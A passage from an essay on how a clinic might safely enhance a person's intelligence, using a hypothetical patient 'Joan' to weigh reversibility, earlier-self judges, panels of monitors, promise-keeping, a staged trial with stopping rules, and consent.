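Small steps make it easier to find the cause of a problem. But because the parts of a brain work together, a problem that appears after the tenth change may come from that change alone or from its combination with any of the previous nine, so undoing the tenth change may be the wrong repair.

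Emulation is clearly the best method for reversing a change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains that digital error correction could keep stored values intact for millions of years, and that copies in several places would survive any local accident. But restoring Joan from last year's copy would erase everything she had learned since then and her memories of everyone she had met, so she would have good reasons to object even if her values were fine.

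### Letting an earlier self judge

Suppose the clinic keeps the first copy of Joan and asks her to judge the latest. The first copy still has Joan's old values, but she may not understand the latest one. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a man who wants to be more altruistic and widens his concern step by step until it includes lifeless objects. One reader suggested letting the first version of the man argue with the last, and accepting the change only if the first was convinced. Another asked how anyone would tell honest persuasion from hypnosis or manipulation.

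The readers also considered limiting the two versions to written statements, or allowing only two or three steps between the judge and the version being judged. These limits would make manipulation harder, but an earlier self with a veto would still block some good changes. For example, a committed racist might never accept a fairer successor's conclusions.

A joke from the discussion illustrates the difficulty. A machine asks a man to identify the first step that went wrong. He says he isn't clever enough and asks the machine to make him a little smarter. The machine then asks him for a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

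The commenter's list suggests a chain in which an old version advises a middle one that can still reverse the newest. Each version then has to understand only the next, but something may be lost at each step. If each of ten versions has a 5% chance of excusing something the previous one would have objected to, the original's standards survive intact only about 60% of the time.

The commenter also thinks the newest version must be honest with its judges, and that some version must be free to rewrite the whole arrangement, which will otherwise become a useless formality. That is probably right, but a version that has drifted could then rewrite the rules in its own favour. The clinic could require a delay and outside approval before any new rule took effect, which would help for as long as the outsiders could follow her reasons.

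### Several monitors

The list also proposes using several monitors, or a vote. These help if the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors independently catches 60% of bad changes and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless ones.

| Who has to object | Bad changes caught | Harmless changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single monitor | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% |
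| At least two of three | 65% | 3% |

The clinic could let any one monitor pause the treatment but require two to reverse it. If all three monitors have the same blind spot, as three copies of Joan might, they will catch no more than one would. The clinic would do better to choose people who know her in different ways, such as a relative, a colleague and someone who has never much liked her.

The figures also depend on the monitors staying as good as they were at the start. One possible danger of enhancement that tsvibt lists is that other people would be worse at noticing when enhanced people were mistaken, lying or overconfident.

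### Keeping a promise alone

Once Joan can outwit everyone who checks her, her friends can rely only on what she chooses to do. The commenter guesses that in many, perhaps most, of the cases where enhancing a mind turns out well, that mind would be keeping a promise. A promise may be more useful than affection because Joan can keep it even when her friends bore her.

The commenter compares this with staying committed to a partner while both people change, except that Joan would be growing alone and would have to go on caring about people who could no longer be her intellectual partners. Another idea on the list is to make the growing mind believe in a final reward or punishment, as many religious people do. The commenter notes that the mind would more or less have to believe something false, and such a belief might not survive a large gain in intelligence.

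*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes choosing people with long careers of helping others, good introspection and signs of empathy, and interviewing their close friends and relatives. Its author agreed that promises matter too, but had no principled way to select for them. He could name only one suitable person, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

A good record may not be enough either. The Swiss leaders' honesty didn't protect them from the effects of gaining power. Joan might also decide that her promise to look after the children meant choosing their friends, careers and opinions, and sincerely believe she was keeping her word. And if she keeps promises because the thought of breaking them makes her uneasy, a treatment that dulled the unease could remove this safeguard along with her affection.

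### A possible trial

The commenter doubts that any formula exists for improving a mind safely, and thinks a growing mind has to keep working out how to proceed. The essay's author is about 95% confident that there is some mathematical theory of how a mind can trust a smarter successor, but sees only about a 10% chance of finding it before superintelligence arrives, so the clinic would probably have to start without one.

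We can combine the proposals into a trial, though nobody has proposed it in this form and the numbers are only illustrative. In the year before the first step, the clinic tests Joan's values repeatedly, records what she does when honesty would put her at a disadvantage, and collects separate reports from close friends and relatives. She writes down which changes she would welcome and which she would hate. An independent panel keeps these records so that she can't revise them later. A group of untreated volunteers takes the same tests. Her friends appoint another guardian for the children, so that she doesn't have power over them while her abilities grow.

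Each stage then raises her ability by half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 IQ points. A six-month wait follows because changes can take months to appear, as when the man with the stimulator began listening to Johnny Cash some months after his operation. Examiners compare her with her original records and with the untreated group. They stop the treatment if her concern for others has fallen by more than an amount fixed beforehand, if two monitors object, or if she refuses an examination. They also stop it if they can no longer judge her conduct without relying on her own explanations. The panel, which doesn't depend on the clinic for money, decides whether to resume.

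If Joan started from an average level, reaching seven standard deviations would take fourteen stages and seven years, rather than the one year in the original story. The rule about her explanations would probably end the trial long before that, perhaps soon after she became smarter than the most capable examiner. A small trial would also miss some problems. About 17% of the Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists had a compulsion, but a trial of twelve such patients would have had about an 11% chance of including nobody with one.

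Trials of brain implants already have some of these features. An ethics committee reviews the plan, the participants give informed consent, and researchers start with a few people. Daniel Rubin and colleagues (2023) reported on 14 people with paralysis who had used BrainGate electrodes for an average of more than two years. The researchers recorded 68 medical problems related to the device, six of them serious, and no deaths or lasting disability from it. This kind of record suits a device that moves a cursor, but Joan's trial would also need to track her values and conduct, and follow her for much longer.

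Stopping rules can end a trial too soon. A trial of brain stimulation for severe depression stopped early because, after six months, 20% of patients with the current on had responded, compared with 17% of those with it off (Holtzheimer et al., 2017). After two years of stimulation, about half had responded, but there was no longer a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this came from the device. If a benefit can take two years to appear, so can a harm, and Joan's six-month examination would miss it.

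The balance of risks and benefits also differs. A person with paralysis may gain a great deal from an implant and bears most of the risk. Joan is healthy, and the worst outcomes would fall on other people, but protecting them isn't the main purpose of ethics committees.

### Who has to agree

Joan can accept the risk of brain surgery for herself, but she can't accept, on the children's behalf, the risk that it will change their guardian. Brennan wants the public to take part in deciding each step, but he doesn't think everyone has to agree, since mobile phones were introduced without a worldwide vote. Joan's friends should also hear about the treatment before it starts and be free to take back anything they have entrusted to her.

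Joan's own consent has to cover many stages. If only the old Joan's consent counts, the present Joan can't refuse the next step, but relying only on the present Joan's consent puts her in the same position as Gandhi with the sixth pill. The clinic could therefore go ahead only when the present Joan wants the next step and it falls within the limits the old Joan wrote down.

Withdrawal is harder to arrange. People in medical research can normally leave at any time without giving a reason. If Joan leaves after the tenth stage, the examinations end but she keeps her new abilities. The clinic could ask her to agree beforehand that it may switch off her implant if she leaves, but it would then be disabling a competent woman who now objects. It couldn't safely remove a graft. A milder condition would be that her friends are told if she leaves, so they can decide what to do about their savings.

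A child who grows from an edited embryo can't consent to the editing, which tsvibt lists as a drawback of the method he favours. Nobody consents to their ordinary genes either, and parents already make permanent choices for their children. That is a good defence of preventing a fatal disease, since almost any child would later be glad of it, but a weaker defence of making a child so clever that she may never meet an equal. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it.

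Brennan's plan makes the problem of consent worse, because it moves the largest changes to an age at which nobody can refuse.

Most of the trial's safeguards would be useless for such a child, because she would have no earlier self. Researchers could follow the first children and stop creating more if they turned out badly, but that wouldn't help the ones already born. Once they grew up, they could refuse further tests, and it would be hard to blame them, since they had never volunteered.
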